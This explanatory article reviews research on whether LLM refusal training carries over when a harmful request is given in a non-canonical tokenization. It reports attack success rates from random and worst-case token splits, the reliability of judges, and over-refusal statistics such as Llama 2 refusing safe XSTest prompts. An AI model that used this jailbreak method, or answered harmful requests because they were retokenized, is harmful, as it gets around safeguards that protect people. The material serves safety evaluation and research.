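# Does safety training carry over when the same text is split into different tokens?

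## What does it mean to tokenize the same text differently?

Tokenization splits text into short pieces called tokens and converts each one to a number, its token ID. The tokens come from a fixed list, the model's vocabulary. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, take in a sequence of these numbers rather than letters or words. They also produce their answers as token IDs, which software turns back into text.

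There are usually a great many ways to cut a text into tokens from that list. The tokenizer, the program that does the cutting, follows fixed rules and always cuts a given text the same way. The model therefore normally sees each training text cut in only one way, including the examples that teach it to refuse harmful requests. Cutting a harmful request differently leaves its text unchanged for a person reading it, but the model may receive numbers that have nothing in common with the usual ones.

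### How the tokenizer arrives at one sequence

Most well-known models use byte-pair encoding, which Sennrich, Haddow and Birch (2015), in *Neural Machine Translation of Rare Words with Subword Units*, adapted from data compression. Vieira, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models over Canonical Byte-Pair Encodings*, list GPT-4o, Llama 3, Gemma, Claude 2 and OLMo 2 among the models that use it.

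The vocabulary starts out as single characters (today usually single bytes, the units in which computers store text). The algorithm counts every pair of neighbouring tokens in a body of text and merges the most frequent pair into a new token. It repeats this with the new token in place until the vocabulary reaches the size its designers want, and it records the merges in order. To encode a new text, the tokenizer splits it into characters and applies the merges in that order. Sennrich and colleagues give a toy example with the four words low, lowest, newer and wider. The first merge joins r to an end-of-word marker, the second joins l and o, the third joins lo and w, and the fourth joins e to the r with its marker. These merges turn "lower", which is not among the four words, into [low, er].

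This procedure applies merges in a fixed order and does not search for the most natural split or the longest tokens. Merges near the top of the list use up letters that later merges might have joined differently. Vieira and colleagues show that GPT-2's tokenizer cuts "Thing" into [T, hing], although Th and ing are both in its vocabulary. *Adversarial Tokenization* (Geh, Shao and Van den Broeck, 2025) gives the example of the Llama 3 tokenizer, which cuts "penguin" into [p, enguin], although [peng, uin] is also a possible split. The fixed order does guarantee that identical texts get identical token sequences. Merges also do not cross the spaces between words, so a word gets the same split in every sentence, as *Broken Tokens?* (Zheng, Liu and colleagues, 2025) points out.

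A text's canonical tokenization is the token sequence that the tokenizer produces for it. Any other sequence of vocabulary tokens that decodes to exactly the same text is non-canonical. Replacing one tokenization of a text with another is called retokenization. Non-canonical sequences exist because merging tokens doesn't remove them from the vocabulary, so a tokenizer that has learned "low" still has "lo", "w" and the single letters. Decoding only concatenates tokens, so [peng, uin] and [p, enguin] both decode to "penguin".

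Vieira and colleagues use this to test a token sequence. They decode it, encode the resulting text, and check whether the original sequence comes back. For GPT-2, [tha, n, ks] (token IDs 12898, 77, 591) fails because it decodes to "thanks", which encodes to a single token (27547).

### Counting the possibilities

With a vocabulary of seven tokens, {c, a, t, s, at, cat, cats}, the word "cats" has four tokenizations: [cats], [cat, s], [c, at, s] and [c, a, t, s]. We can list them all for a word this short, but for longer text it helps to go through position by position and ask which tokens could end there. Let N(i) be the number of ways to tokenize the first i letters, with N(0) = 1 for the empty string.

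- c: only the token c can end here, so N(1) = N(0) = 1.
- ca: only a can come last, since ca is not a token, so N(2) = N(1) = 1.
- cat: the last token can be t, at or cat, so N(3) = N(2) + N(1) + N(0) = 3.
- cats: the last token can be s or cats, so N(4) = N(3) + N(0) = 4.

Each step adds up a few earlier numbers, so the count takes little computation even when the result is very large. Pohl, Cognetta and colleagues (2025), in *Decoding-Free Sampling Strategies for LLM Marginalization*, run the same sum backwards from the end of the text and use it to draw tokenizations at random, each with equal probability. Of the four tokenizations of "cats", two begin with c, one with cat and one with cats. Their method therefore picks c as the first token half the time, and cat and cats a quarter of the time each, then repeats the procedure on the remaining text.

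The number of tokenizations grows with length because the choices for each part of the text multiply. No token in the toy vocabulary spans the join in "catscats", so each of the four ways to split the first half can go with each of the four ways to split the second, which makes 16. Ten copies of the word, 40 letters in all, have 4¹⁰ tokenizations, a little over a million. Tokens that spanned the joins would add more. A text of n characters can have at most 2ⁿ⁻¹ tokenizations, because a tokenization either splits the text or doesn't at each of the n − 1 gaps between characters. For "cats" that limit is eight, but half of those splits are impossible because they need ca, ts or ats, which are not tokens.

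Real vocabularies hold tens of thousands of tokens or more, so even a text as short as "Hello, world" has hundreds of tokenizations. Geh, Zhang and colleagues (2024) found that the abstract of their paper, *Where is the signal in tokenization space?*, has more than 10²⁶⁷ tokenizations under the Llama 2 vocabulary.

### How far a tokenization is from the canonical one

In symbols, the set of tokenizations of a text x under a vocabulary V is

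T(x) = { (t₁, …, tₖ) : every tᵢ is in V, and t₁t₂…tₖ = x }.

*The Foundations of Tokenization* (Gastaldi, Terilla and colleagues, 2024) proves that a text can be tokenized in only finitely many ways if no token decodes to an empty string, because a tokenization then cannot have more tokens than the text has characters.

Depth says how far a member of this set lies from the canonical one, and researchers measure it in two ways. Wolf, Kudriashov and Vaintrob (2026), in *Retokenization Reveals the Gap Between Semantics and Behavior*, count the added tokens, that is, the length of the sequence minus the length of the canonical one. Zheng and colleagues divide the first length by the second. If [cats] is the canonical tokenization in the toy example, the depths are these:

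| Tokenization of "cats" | Added tokens | Length ratio |
|---|---|---|
| [cats] | 0 | 1 |
| [cat, s] | 1 | 2 |
| [c, at, s] | 2 | 3 |
| [c, a, t, s] | 3 | 4 |

The two measures diverge on longer texts. One extra token in a 20-token prompt gives a ratio of only 1.05, so a depth figure is hard to interpret unless the reader knows which measure it uses.

Both measures also ignore where the cuts fall. [peng, uin] has as many tokens as [p, enguin], so its depth is zero by the first measure, yet the two sequences share no token. Depth can even be negative. GPT-2's canonical tokenization of "Thinging" is [T, hing, ing], which has three tokens, while [Th, inging] has two. Geh and colleagues avoid the problem with an edit distance that counts the insertions needed to turn one sequence into the other, but not the deletions. By this measure, [peng, uin] is at a distance of two from [p, enguin]. The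 simpler measures work well enough for the deep splits in most experiments, where a text ends up with many more tokens than it started with.

### The probability of a text

A language model assigns a probability to each possible next token given the tokens so far. Multiplying these along a sequence gives the probability of the sequence, P(t). A text has many sequences, so its own probability is a sum over all of them:

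P(x) = Σ P(t), over every t in T(x).

The sum has four terms for "cats", but nobody can compute it exactly for ordinary prose. Geh and colleagues prove in the 2024 paper that the problem is #P-hard, and computer scientists believe no efficient method can solve such problems. Researchers therefore estimate the sum from samples.

Their estimates put nearly all of the probability on the canonical tokenization, usually so much that the others hardly matter. Pohl and colleagues attribute this to training on canonical text. Gastaldi and colleagues note that the other tokenizations still get some probability, because the function that turns a network's scores into probabilities cannot output an exact zero. Much of this remaining probability goes to tokenizations close to the canonical one, such as those with a single token split in two. One of the odd exceptions is "tongueless" (with a space in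 front), where Google's Gemma model gives about 0.52 of the probability to [tongue, less] and about 0.47 to the canonical version, which has three tokens.

A low probability means that the model would rarely write such a sequence itself. But anyone who can submit token IDs instead of text can supply one as a prompt. The model's response then depends on the probabilities of continuations given the prompt's tokens, not on the probability of the prompt itself. Wolf and colleagues observe that canonical training constrains those continuation probabilities for one member of T(x) and leaves them unspecified for all the others. Models still understand many such prompts, but refusing a request is a different ability from understanding it, and models learn to refuse largely at a separate stage.

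### How models learn to refuse

In pretraining, a model learns to predict very large amounts of text. It learns to refuse mostly in the training that follows, and *Tulu 3* (Lambert, Morrison and colleagues, 2024) gives one full recipe for that training. The recipe begins with supervised fine-tuning, where the model trains on prompts paired with good responses. When the prompt is harmful, the good response is a refusal. Of the 939,344 prompts at this stage, about 111,000 concern safety or other requests that a model should turn down or handle with care.

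Up to 50,000 of those came from a dataset that Han and colleagues (2024) assembled in *WildGuard*. Its training set includes harmful and benign prompts, direct and disguised requests, and both compliant answers and refusals.

Preference training comes next. Each example contains two responses to the same prompt, one marked as better, and training shifts probability from the worse response to the better one. For a harmful prompt, the better response is again typically a refusal. The smaller *Tulu 3* model averaged 93.1 on six safety tests after supervised fine-tuning, 87.2 after preference training and 85.5 at the end of the whole process, so in this recipe the model learned to refuse mostly from the supervised examples.

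The prompts used in safety training pass through the tokenizer like any other text. Wolf and colleagues state that pretraining and supervised fine-tuning use only canonical sequences, and that models can be trained on non-canonical ones only when the training text is their own output. Geh and colleagues similarly state that safety methods in general, including supervised fine-tuning, preference training and red teaming (deliberate attempts to make a model misbehave), do not account for non-canonical tokenizations.

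### How researchers score refusal

To measure refusal, researchers send a model harmful requests that were not in its training data. A second model, the judge, labels each response as safe or unsafe. The share labelled unsafe is the unsafe-response rate, which papers usually call the attack success rate. Wolf and colleagues use 200 requests from AdvBench, a standard collection of harmful instructions. Their judge is Llama Guard 3, a model made for this kind of labelling.

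Judges make mistakes, and here they seem to label too many responses unsafe. When a member of the team checked 56 responses that Llama Guard had labelled unsafe, 39 gave real help with the harmful request, and most of the others were off topic or were refusals. A second judge, the HarmBench classifier, produced lower unsafe-response rates in every comparison. The exact rates are therefore somewhat doubtful, and a difference between two rates from the same judge is better evidence. Some studies use a graded score instead. Geh and colleagues use StrongREJECT, which scores from 0 to 1 how well a response answers the harmful request.

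A model that refused everything would have an unsafe-response rate of zero but be useless, so researchers also measure over-refusal, the refusal of harmless requests. They usually measure it with *XSTest* (Röttger, Kirk and colleagues, 2023), a handwritten test set of 250 safe prompts that resemble unsafe ones on the surface, such as "What's the best way to gut a fish?", and 200 unsafe prompts for contrast. The original Llama 2 chat model, with its default instructions, refused 38% of the safe prompts outright and another 21.6% in part.

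Röttger and colleagues read and labelled those responses themselves. Wolf and colleagues use a program that looks for typical refusal phrases near the start of a response. This takes less work, but in a test on prompts with eight altered characters the program missed between 7% and 30.5% of refusals, depending on the model. Small differences in over-refusal may therefore come from the detection method.

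### The question

Wolf and colleagues want a model to behave the same way on a prompt under every tokenization of it. A prompt can have more than 10²⁶⁷ tokenizations, too many for any experiment to try them all. Researchers either draw tokenizations at random, which shows how a model does on a typical split, or search for a worst-case tokenization that makes the model fail. A model may do well on the first test and badly on the second. Both tests keep the text x fixed and vary only the tokenization t, chosen from T(x). The question is whether a model that refuses x in its canonical tokenization still refuses when it receives x as a different t, and whether it still answers the harmless requests that it answered before.

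## How well do models understand text split in an unusual way?

Recent models can mostly handle English text in non-canonical tokenizations, even though they were trained only on canonical ones. Zheng and colleagues tested three instruction-tuned models, which are trained after pretraining to answer requests, on questions from 20 benchmarks covering school science, general knowledge, mathematics, reading and common sense. Each model received the questions in their canonical tokenization, in a random one and as single characters. The researchers drew the random tokenizations uniformly from all those that split the canonical tokens into smaller ones.

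The table shows what share of its canonical performance each model kept, averaged over the benchmarks. In model names, 7B means seven billion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts.

| Model | Random split | Single characters |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 93.4% | 90.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 87.7% | 79.4% |
| OLMo-2-7B | 73.1% | 62.0% |

The models rank in the same order on canonical text, so Zheng and colleagues suggest that stronger models are generally more robust. They tested only three models, but comparisons within a model family also support this. *Word Recovery in Large Language Models Enables Character-Level Tokenization Robustness* (Yang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reports results on ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions with four answer options. When the text was split into single characters, the 1.5B version of Qwen2.5 lost 24.5 percentage points, the 3B version lost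 6.7 and the 7B version lost 2.3. Size isn't the only factor, since Mistral-7B lost 58.4 points and ended at 25.1%, about what guessing would give.

The averages in the table also overstate how much performance models keep, because models can get some answers right by guessing. In the tests by Zheng and colleagues, OLMo-2-7B fell from 85.4% to 36.4% on ARC-Easy when it received text split into single characters. It kept 43% of its original score, but less than a fifth of its lead over guessing, which would get a quarter of the answers right. Accounting for guessing makes little difference for Qwen-2.5-7B, which only fell from 94.4% to 90.8%.

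How finely the text is split also affects performance. Zheng and colleagues produced tokenizations of many depths by making the tokenizer randomly skip some merges, which leaves the text in smaller pieces. Performance generally fell as the length ratio rose.

On some tasks, however, models do worse with the canonical tokenization than with finer splits. Llama-3.1-8B counted letters in a word correctly 66.5% of the time with canonical tokens and 73.5% with single-character tokens. Single-character tokens also raised its accuracy from 68.6% to 82.9% on a task where it picked the right description of a piece of code from four options. Zheng and colleagues think finer splits may give the model more direct access to spelling.

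The largest gain came in adding and subtracting ten-digit numbers, where accuracy rose from 36.5% to 70.2%. Llama's tokenizer groups digits in threes from the left, so 1000000 becomes [100, 000, 0]. The researchers instead grouped them from the right, as people do when they write 1,000,000, so it became [1, 000, 000]. Both versions have the same number of tokens, so the depth is zero and the gain comes entirely from where the digits are split.

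### Understanding a request and answering it fluently

These models had all finished their training. Base models, which have only gone through pretraining, behave very differently. Zheng and colleagues gave the base versions of OLMo 2 and Llama 3.1 a set of everyday requests split into single characters. At best, 31.7% of the words in the output were among the 10,000 most common English words. When someone who likes to have guests asked for a recipe, the reply began "I aam glade tio hear" and went on, with similar misspellings, about having guests at home. The base model had evidently picked up what the request was about, but it couldn't write a normal sentence in response.

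Models that had also gone through supervised fine-tuning wrote far better, and the later stages of training added comparatively little. To find out which part of fine-tuning caused the improvement, Zheng and colleagues trained a small base model, Llama-3.2-1B, on instructions and responses from the *Tulu 3* data. They then repeated the training several times, changing one thing each time. With the standard procedure, the model scored 0.786 for spelling on requests split into single characters.

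In one test, the researchers changed the loss, the measure of error that training reduces. Fine-tuning normally counts only errors on the response, so the model doesn't learn to predict the instruction. When the researchers also counted errors on the instruction, as pretraining does, the model still answered fluently.

The chat template mattered much more. The template is the fixed text, usually including special tokens, that marks where the user's message ends and the model's reply begins. Plain "Question:" and "Answer:" labels worked as a substitute, but with neither the template nor the labels, the spelling score dropped to 0.07.

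The template alone wasn't enough either. In another run, the researchers removed the instructions, cut each response in two, and presented the first part as the user's message and the rest as the reply. The model learned to continue a text across the template instead of answering a request, and it scored only 0.181. A model seems to need examples in which a marked boundary separates a request from its reply.

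To explain these results, Zheng and colleagues propose that base and fine-tuned models both understand unusually split words but treat them as misspelled. A base model continues a text in the same style, so it produces misspellings too. A fine-tuned model has learned to reply in clean prose however the user writes.

The base and fine-tuned versions of Llama-3.1-8B were given two tests using common English words. In the first, the model had to repeat a word that was split into single characters, correcting any typos. The base model succeeded 90.8% of the time and the fine-tuned model 92.0%, so the base model recognises the words about as well. In the second, the model saw a correctly spelled word split into single characters next to a real misspelling in canonical tokens, and had to say which one contained the mistake. The base model was right 48.2% of the time and the fine-tuned model 55.8%,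 compared with 50% for guessing.

The second result fits the hypothesis, but it only shows that the models can barely tell an odd split from a spelling mistake, and they might struggle with that for some other reason. Wolf and colleagues found that training a model on retokenized harmful prompts also made it more robust to typos in such prompts, which gives the hypothesis some further support.

### How models put words back together

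Many words are split even in canonical text, because the vocabulary has no single token for most rare words. A model therefore has to learn to combine pieces into words even if it never receives an unusual split. Researchers call this detokenization, a term that *Weight-based Analysis of Detokenization in Language Models* (2025) traces to a 2022 paper by Elhage and colleagues. Wolf and colleagues think models can read non-canonical text because of their practice with these ordinary fragments.

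A language model passes its input through a stack of layers, 32 of them in a typical 7B model. For each token, the model keeps a hidden state, a long list of numbers that every layer updates in two steps. Attention first brings in information from earlier tokens, and then a feed-forward network processes each token's state separately.

Kaplan, Oren and colleagues (2024), in *From Tokens to Words*, took words that are single tokens in Llama 2's vocabulary and split them at random into two to five pieces. For example, "cats" became [ca, ts], which are both tokens in this vocabulary, though not in the toy one used earlier. They then checked which token in the vocabulary was the closest match to the hidden state of the last piece, here "ts". In the first few layers, the closest match was rarely the original word. From about layer 8 it usually was, and in layer 15 it was the original word more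 than 80% of the time. For 93.2% of the words, the original was the closest match in at least one layer.

The same test is a reason for caution about the misspelling hypothesis. When Kaplan and colleagues put typos into the words instead of splitting them, the hidden state matched the correct word only about 40% of the time. A typo also removes information, so we would expect some difference. Still, the model recovers split words much more reliably than misspelled ones, even if it can't identify which words were split and which were misspelled.

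Words that normally take several tokens need a different test, because the vocabulary has no entry to compare them with. Kaplan and colleagues took the hidden state of such a word's last token and inserted it into a new prompt that told the model to repeat the word. Llama 2 wrote out the whole word 64% of the time when the state came from layers 5 to 7. It produced several tokens from a single hidden state, so that state must have represented the whole word. The model couldn't reproduce about 23% of these words from any layer's hidden state, which suggests that it has no unified representation of them.

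Attention and the feed-forward networks seem to play different roles in combining the pieces of a split word. In the first two layers, the word's last token attends more to the tokens before it than a single-token word does, and in later layers it attends to them less. Feed-forward networks then add something close to the full word to the hidden state. Kaplan and colleagues saw this for 85% of the words they examined, and it happened before the word could be read from the hidden state. They compare this to looking up a word in an internal dictionary.

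*Inside the LLM Word Factory* (2026) finds a similar division of labour in twelve models. A few attention heads (the separate units that make up attention) in an early layer pass a weak signal from the preceding token to the last piece of the word, and the feed-forward network in that layer combines the two. The models do most of this in the first 6% to 30% of their layers. A single direction in the early hidden states can predict whether the model will assemble the word. Given one word that the model assembles and one that it doesn't, this direction ranks them correctly 94% of the time for isolated words and 97% in natural text.

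Yang and colleagues tested text split entirely into single characters. In each layer, they checked whether each of the text's canonical tokens was among the five closest matches to any hidden state. The share of tokens found this way, which they call the recovery score, reached a maximum of 51.1% to 96.8% across layers, depending on the model and benchmark. Random splits into larger pieces gave similar curves across layers. Longer tokens were generally harder to recover, especially for Qwen2.5-7B, which recovered 86% of two-letter tokens but only 39% of those with five letters or more.

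To test whether the model uses the word found in its hidden states, Yang and colleagues subtracted the part of those states that pointed towards the canonical token and measured accuracy on the benchmarks. Accuracy fell sharply when they began subtracting in the early layers but hardly changed when they began in the late ones, so the model had apparently already used the information by then. In another experiment, they stopped characters of the same canonical token from attending to one another and left all other attention unchanged. Doing this in the first five layers lowered the recovery score for every model, and accuracy fell much more when the blocking started early than when it started late.

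Recovery only partly explains which models cope with unusual splits. On ARC-Easy, Qwen2.5-7B had a recovery score of 53.8% and lost 2.3 points, while Llama-3.2-3B had a higher score, 69.9%, but lost 35.8 points. Either Qwen manages without the missing words or the method fails to find them. Yang and colleagues report that within a model family, models that recover more words in early layers are more robust, but they could not explain the differences between families.

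### How the ability develops in pretraining

If models learn from ordinary text how to reassemble words, they should get better at it during pretraining. Jain, Day and Can (2026) tested this in *Emergent retokenization symmetry in large language models*, using versions of OLMo-2-7B saved at different points in its training. They gave each version programming problems in canonical and non-canonical tokenizations and compared the hidden states at the end of the prompt. The difference would be zero if the model treated all tokenizations alike.

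As pretraining went on, the average difference shrank, though never to zero, in every layer examined except the last, where it grew. Prompts with typos showed the same pattern, so the model seems to become less sensitive to disturbances in general, not only to unusual splits. The growth in the last layer is hard to interpret. According to Jain and colleagues, that layer differs from the previous one only by a step that rescales the numbers, which may account for some of the growth.

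Jain and colleagues also measured whether the model could still solve the problems. They gave it several tokenizations of each problem and counted a success if at least one led to a working program. Success rose gradually during pretraining and then jumped at supervised fine-tuning, and they conclude that the training after pretraining matters most. However, success on canonical prompts rose at the same time. Much of the jump may therefore reflect general improvement in following instructions and writing code.

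These findings are compatible with those of Zheng and colleagues. Models seem to gain most of their understanding of unusually split text during pretraining, which is why a base model can repeat a word it receives letter by letter. Supervised fine-tuning then teaches the model to answer fluently.

Jain and colleagues also found that the effect of a new tokenization varies from problem to problem. The fine-tuned OLMo-2-7B did worse on some easy problems when the split changed. It solved a few others only in a non-canonical tokenization, even though the researchers sampled many answers to the canonical prompt.

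### Some splits do far more harm than others

Benchmark scores can't show which cut caused a failure, because a question usually contains many cuts and the answer is simply right or wrong. Wolf and colleagues used a finer measure. They took a sentence and a particular continuation of it, split one canonical token in two, and recorded how much less likely the model considered the continuation:

Δ = log P(continuation | canonical tokens) − log P(continuation | one token split)

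With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat. The value is positive when the split made the continuation less likely and negative when the split made it more likely.

One experiment tested every possible single split in twenty sentences, 526 in all, on the base version of OLMo-2-7B. The median split lowered the log-probability of the continuation by 0.11 nats, making it about 10% less likely, while 39.2% of the splits made the continuation more likely. The largest drop was 4.02 nats, from splitting "river" into [riv, er] in "The river had carved a deep canyon over", which made the continuation about 56 times less likely. Among the splits that made the continuation less likely, the worst tenth accounted for a third of the total drop in log-probability.

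It is hard to predict which splits will be harmful. Wolf and colleagues tried to predict the change from seven properties of a split, including how common the token and its two halves are, how long the token is and where the cut falls. The sentence a split came from explained 18% of the variation by itself, and adding all seven properties raised this to only 21%. Results for Wikipedia prose were close to those for the constructed sentences. The change was larger for computer code, with a median of +0.29 nats.

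The researchers then made up to 20 random splits in a row in each of sixteen sentences. The average damage rose with the number of added tokens in every sentence, consistent with the decline that Zheng and colleagues saw on benchmarks, but the rate varied widely. In nine sentences each further split tended to do more harm than the one before, in four it tended to do less, and in three there was no clear trend. The number of added tokens alone explained 36% of the variation across all the sequences. Differences between the sentences explained another 43%, and which tokens were randomly split explained only 21%. The number of added tokens is therefore a rather poor guide to how much damage splitting will do in a given prompt.

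Fine-tuning also changes which positions are sensitive to splitting. In OLMo-2 and a Tulu 3 model, roughly 30% to 44% of the base model's sensitivity pattern remained after post-training, and in the newer Olmo-3 only about 10% did. So the effect of splitting "river" in a base model is a poor guide to what the same split would do in a chat model.

### Languages other than English

Most of this evidence comes from English, which makes up much of the training data and gets a large share of the tokens in most vocabularies. In *Language Models are not Equally Robust to Non-Canonical Tokenization across Languages*, Ghosh and Jyothi (2026) tested models in 27 languages on six benchmarks. They note that unusual splits can also arise unintentionally. Engineers sometimes trim or replace a model's vocabulary after pretraining, for example to serve a new language better, and the model then receives familiar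 words split in unfamiliar ways.

Averaged over languages and benchmarks, Llama-3.1-8B lost 23.8% of its canonical performance on random splits, Qwen3-8B lost 11.4% and Gemma-3-12B lost 9.9%. When the text was split into single characters, they lost 41.0%, 16.1% and 20.9%. The same Llama model had lost only about 12% on random splits in the mostly English tests by Zheng and colleagues. The two studies used different benchmarks, so the comparison is rough, but performance in English also dropped little within the new study. On multiple-choice science questions, Qwen3-8B stayed close to its canonical accuracy in English at every depth, while its accuracy in Basque, Dutch and Hungarian fell noticeably.

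Larger models were again somewhat more robust. On a multilingual reading test, random splits reduced performance by 14.6% for the 4B version of Qwen3, 12.0% for the 8B version and 10.8% for the 14B version. Zheng and colleagues found that models did better when they wrote out an answer than when they chose a letter. They suggest that this is because the model writes in canonical tokens, which soon give it normal text to build on. However, Ghosh and Jyothi found that tasks with written answers were more sensitive to unusual splits overall, so this advantage may not hold outside English or may depend on the benchmarks.

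Ghosh and Jyothi link the differences between languages to fragmentation, the average number of tokens per word in the canonical tokenization. They report that models are more sensitive to unusual splits in more fragmented languages. They also found that, within English, questions with more fragmented canonical text were more likely to be answered incorrectly after a random split. The relationship was similar in Chinese but much weaker in Basque and Italian. Fragmentation may be only part of the explanation, since languages with little training data also tend to be highly fragmented, and the study does not separate the two.

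The relationship does not hold at the far end of the scale. Qwen's tokenizer already cuts Gujarati almost into single characters, so a typical sentence has only about a dozen possible tokenizations, compared with around 10⁶⁰ under Gemma's vocabulary. When given single characters, Qwen3-8B lost less than two points on Gujarati science questions, while Gemma-3-12B lost more than ten. Qwen looks robust here mainly because there was little left to split. Ghosh and Jyothi left Gujarati and eight similar languages out of their main comparison for this reason.

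Unusual splits make a prompt longer, which might lower accuracy by itself. To test this, the researchers used only non-canonical tokenizations at most 5% longer than the canonical one. Accuracy still fell in 23 of 24 languages, so length can't be the whole explanation. The average loss was under three points, though, while unrestricted random splits lowered even the most robust model's accuracy by more than six points on the same benchmark. Tokenizations of nearly the same length probably also leave more of the original tokens intact, so the test doesn't show how much of the difference is due to length. The loss was a tenth of a point in English and almost eight points in Hungarian. Ghosh and Jyothi note that researchers had shown only for English that a tokenization chosen to make a model fail can get past its safety training.

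## Do models still refuse when only the tokenization changes?

Models usually still refuse, but much less reliably than with the canonical tokenization. The clearest evidence comes from Wolf and colleagues, who gave the chat model OLMo-2-7B-Instruct the same 200 harmful requests in different tokenizations. The model gave no unsafe responses when the requests had their canonical tokenization. When random splits added 21 to 40 tokens to a request, 22.8% of attempts produced an unsafe response. The rate reached 40.0% with worst-case tokenizations.

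The results for two smaller models, from Meta and Google, cover only canonical and worst-case tokenizations:

| Model | Canonical | Random, 21 to 40 added tokens | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-2-7B | 0.0% | 22.8% | 40.0% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 1.0% | not reported | 32.0% |
| gemma-3-4b | 3.0% | not reported | 38.5% |

The canonical and worst-case rates come from greedy decoding, in which the model always writes the most probable token, so each prompt has a single response. Chatbots usually pick tokens partly at random. When Wolf and colleagues sampled eight responses per prompt this way, the worst-case rates were similar, at 45.8% for OLMo-2, 39.4% for Llama and 37.2% for gemma. The choice of requests doesn't seem to matter much either, as Llama's sampled rate was 32.4% on 200 harmful requests from another collection, WildJailbreak.

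The differences between the three models are too small to rank them. With 200 requests, the 95% interval for OLMo-2's worst-case rate runs from about 33% to 47%. For every model, the difference between canonical and worst-case input is far larger than the width of that interval.

### Random splits

Random splits are a better guide to how far ordinary safety training carries over, because they aren't chosen to elicit unsafe responses. OLMo-2 responded safely to them in about 77% of attempts. It may have refused less often, because irrelevant or incoherent answers can also count as safe. Such answers probably become more common as the text is split into smaller tokens.

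The test also split its prompts into many small pieces. The harmless request "Write a short guide to growing tomatoes on a balcony in summer" has 12 words and about as many canonical tokens. Adding 21 tokens would nearly triple its token count, and adding 40 would split it almost entirely into single letters. The 22.8% is therefore a poor estimate for a prompt with only one or two words split differently.

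The random figure of 22.8% and the worst-case figure of 40.0% also count different things. The random figure is the share of attempts that got an unsafe response, with each attempt using one random tokenization. The worst-case figure is the share of requests, 80 out of 200, that got an unsafe response when a search picked the tokenization. Trying several random tokenizations of each request would therefore get unsafe responses to more than 22.8% of the requests. If every request were equally likely to get an unsafe response, two attempts at each would get one for 1 − 0.772², or about 40%, of the requests. Some requests probably get unsafe responses much more readily than others, in which case the two attempts would often succeed on the same requests and the total would be below 40%.

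We also can't attribute the whole difference between 22.8% and 40.0% to the search, because some of it may come from how finely the text was split. The random figure covers a range of depths, and Wolf and colleagues did not match it request by request to the depth of the worst-case tokenizations.

Typos weaken refusal too. Wolf and colleagues replaced eight random characters in each harmful request and gave OLMo-2 the altered text in its canonical tokenization. The unsafe-response rate rose from zero to 19.5%, not far below the rate for random splits, although typos also damage the text itself.

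### Distance from the canonical tokenization

Geh and colleagues reported in 2025 that retokenization can get past safety training. To see how the effect depends on edit distance from the canonical tokenization, they took one harmful request and drew 16 random tokenizations at each distance. They generated 32 responses to each tokenization and scored them with StrongREJECT. For Llama 3 (1B parameters), Gemma 2 (2B) and OLMo 2 (7B), the canonical tokenization tended to get the lowest scores, and scores tended to rise with distance.

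OLMo 2's scores seemed to keep rising, while Llama 3's rose and then fell. Geh and colleagues suggest that Llama 3 gradually lost the meaning of the request, whereas OLMo 2 retained it better. This fits their test on 15 harmless multiple-choice questions, where average accuracy declined smoothly with distance. Splitting a harmful request more finely can thus make a model less likely to refuse but also less able to give a useful answer, and both affect the score.

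However, all three curves come from a single request. The 512 responses at each distance show fairly precisely how the models treat that request, but not whether they treat other harmful requests the same way. There is some reason to expect that they don't, since in the earlier experiments on harmless sentences, the damage from splitting varied a great deal from one sentence to another.

In the same paper, Geh and colleagues tested worst-case tokenizations much more broadly, on 665 requests from three collections. The average StrongREJECT score rose in all nine combinations of model and collection, by between 0.06 (from 0.042 to 0.104) and 0.34 (from 0.176 to 0.517). Separate safety classifiers, which screen prompts for a chatbot, also missed harmful requests more often with these tokenizations.

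### How reliable are the rates?

The exact rates depend heavily on the judge. In the hand-labelled sample mentioned earlier, about 70% of Llama Guard's unsafe labels were correct. If the same proportion holds for the rates above, OLMo-2's worst-case rate falls from 40% to about 28%, and its rate on random splits from 23% to about 16%. These estimates are rough because so few responses were labelled. The true share of correct labels could plausibly be anywhere between 57% and 80%, which would put the worst-case rate between 23% and 32%.

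Wolf and colleagues also labelled 50 responses on which their measuring tools had disagreed. Llama Guard's precision was again about two thirds, but it flagged all 26 harmful responses. Its errors seem to be mostly false alarms, which makes the finding of no unsafe responses to canonical prompts more credible. Some uncertainty would remain even with a perfect judge, because a model with a true unsafe rate of up to about 1.5% could still produce no unsafe responses to 200 requests.

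The judge's false alarms are probably more common for retokenized prompts than for canonical ones, so they probably exaggerate the difference between the two. A model usually answers a canonical harmful request with a clear refusal, which is easy to label, while a retokenized request may get a confused reply. More than half of the false alarms in the first sample were off-topic replies. Judge errors can't explain the whole difference, though, because most of the flagged responses really were harmful.

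Rates are lower with stricter judges, but the effect is still clear. With the HarmBench classifier, OLMo 2's worst-case rate was at least 13%. Geh and colleagues had OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini rate responses from 1 to 5 for harmfulness and counted only those with the top score. By this measure, OLMo 2's rate on AdvBench rose from 0.3% with canonical tokens to 10.8% with worst-case ones. The most comparable figure from Wolf and colleagues is the sampled rate of 45.8%. The two studies differ in other details, but much of this gap probably comes from their different definitions of failure.

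The problem also occurs with other attacks. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (Nguyen, Menon and colleagues, 2026) compared eight methods of getting past safety training on three open models. Attacks using languages with little training data had an average success rate of 96.0% when the researchers judged responses by keywords, but 2.7% when a Qwen3 model judged them using StrongREJECT's scoring instructions.

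The measured success rate also depends on how many responses are sampled. Nguyen and colleagues sampled 100 responses to each unchanged harmful request, and the success rate was 100% by keywords and 50% by the Qwen3 judge. OLMo-2's rate of zero on canonical prompts comes from one greedy response per request, so it doesn't show that the model would refuse every time if sampled repeatedly. The comparison with worst-case tokenizations is still fair, because those also got one greedy response each.

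### The corrected evaluation

Wolf and colleagues corrected one of their main figures, OLMo-2's worst-case rate, from 56.5% in the first submitted version of their paper to 40.0% after finding a mistake in their evaluation. The existing code they used for the search got the chat template for OLMo models wrong in two places. The model generated its responses without the text that marks the start of its own turn, and the search left out a line break.

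Wolf and colleagues corrected the template and repeated every attack on every model. They also describe some changes to how the search runs, so the template may not account for the whole drop, but it could easily account for much of it. The chat-template experiments by Zheng and colleagues suggest that a model without that marker may be more inclined to continue the user's text than to refuse.

The corrected estimate is 16.5 percentage points lower but still far from the canonical rate. The code came from Geh and colleagues, so if they used the same version for their own experiments, their OLMo 2 scores may also be too high. Their Llama and Gemma results shouldn't be affected, because the mistakes were in the part of the code for OLMo.

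One person hand-labelled each of the two samples. Both contain responses from before the correction, so the judge's precision may be somewhat different on the new responses.

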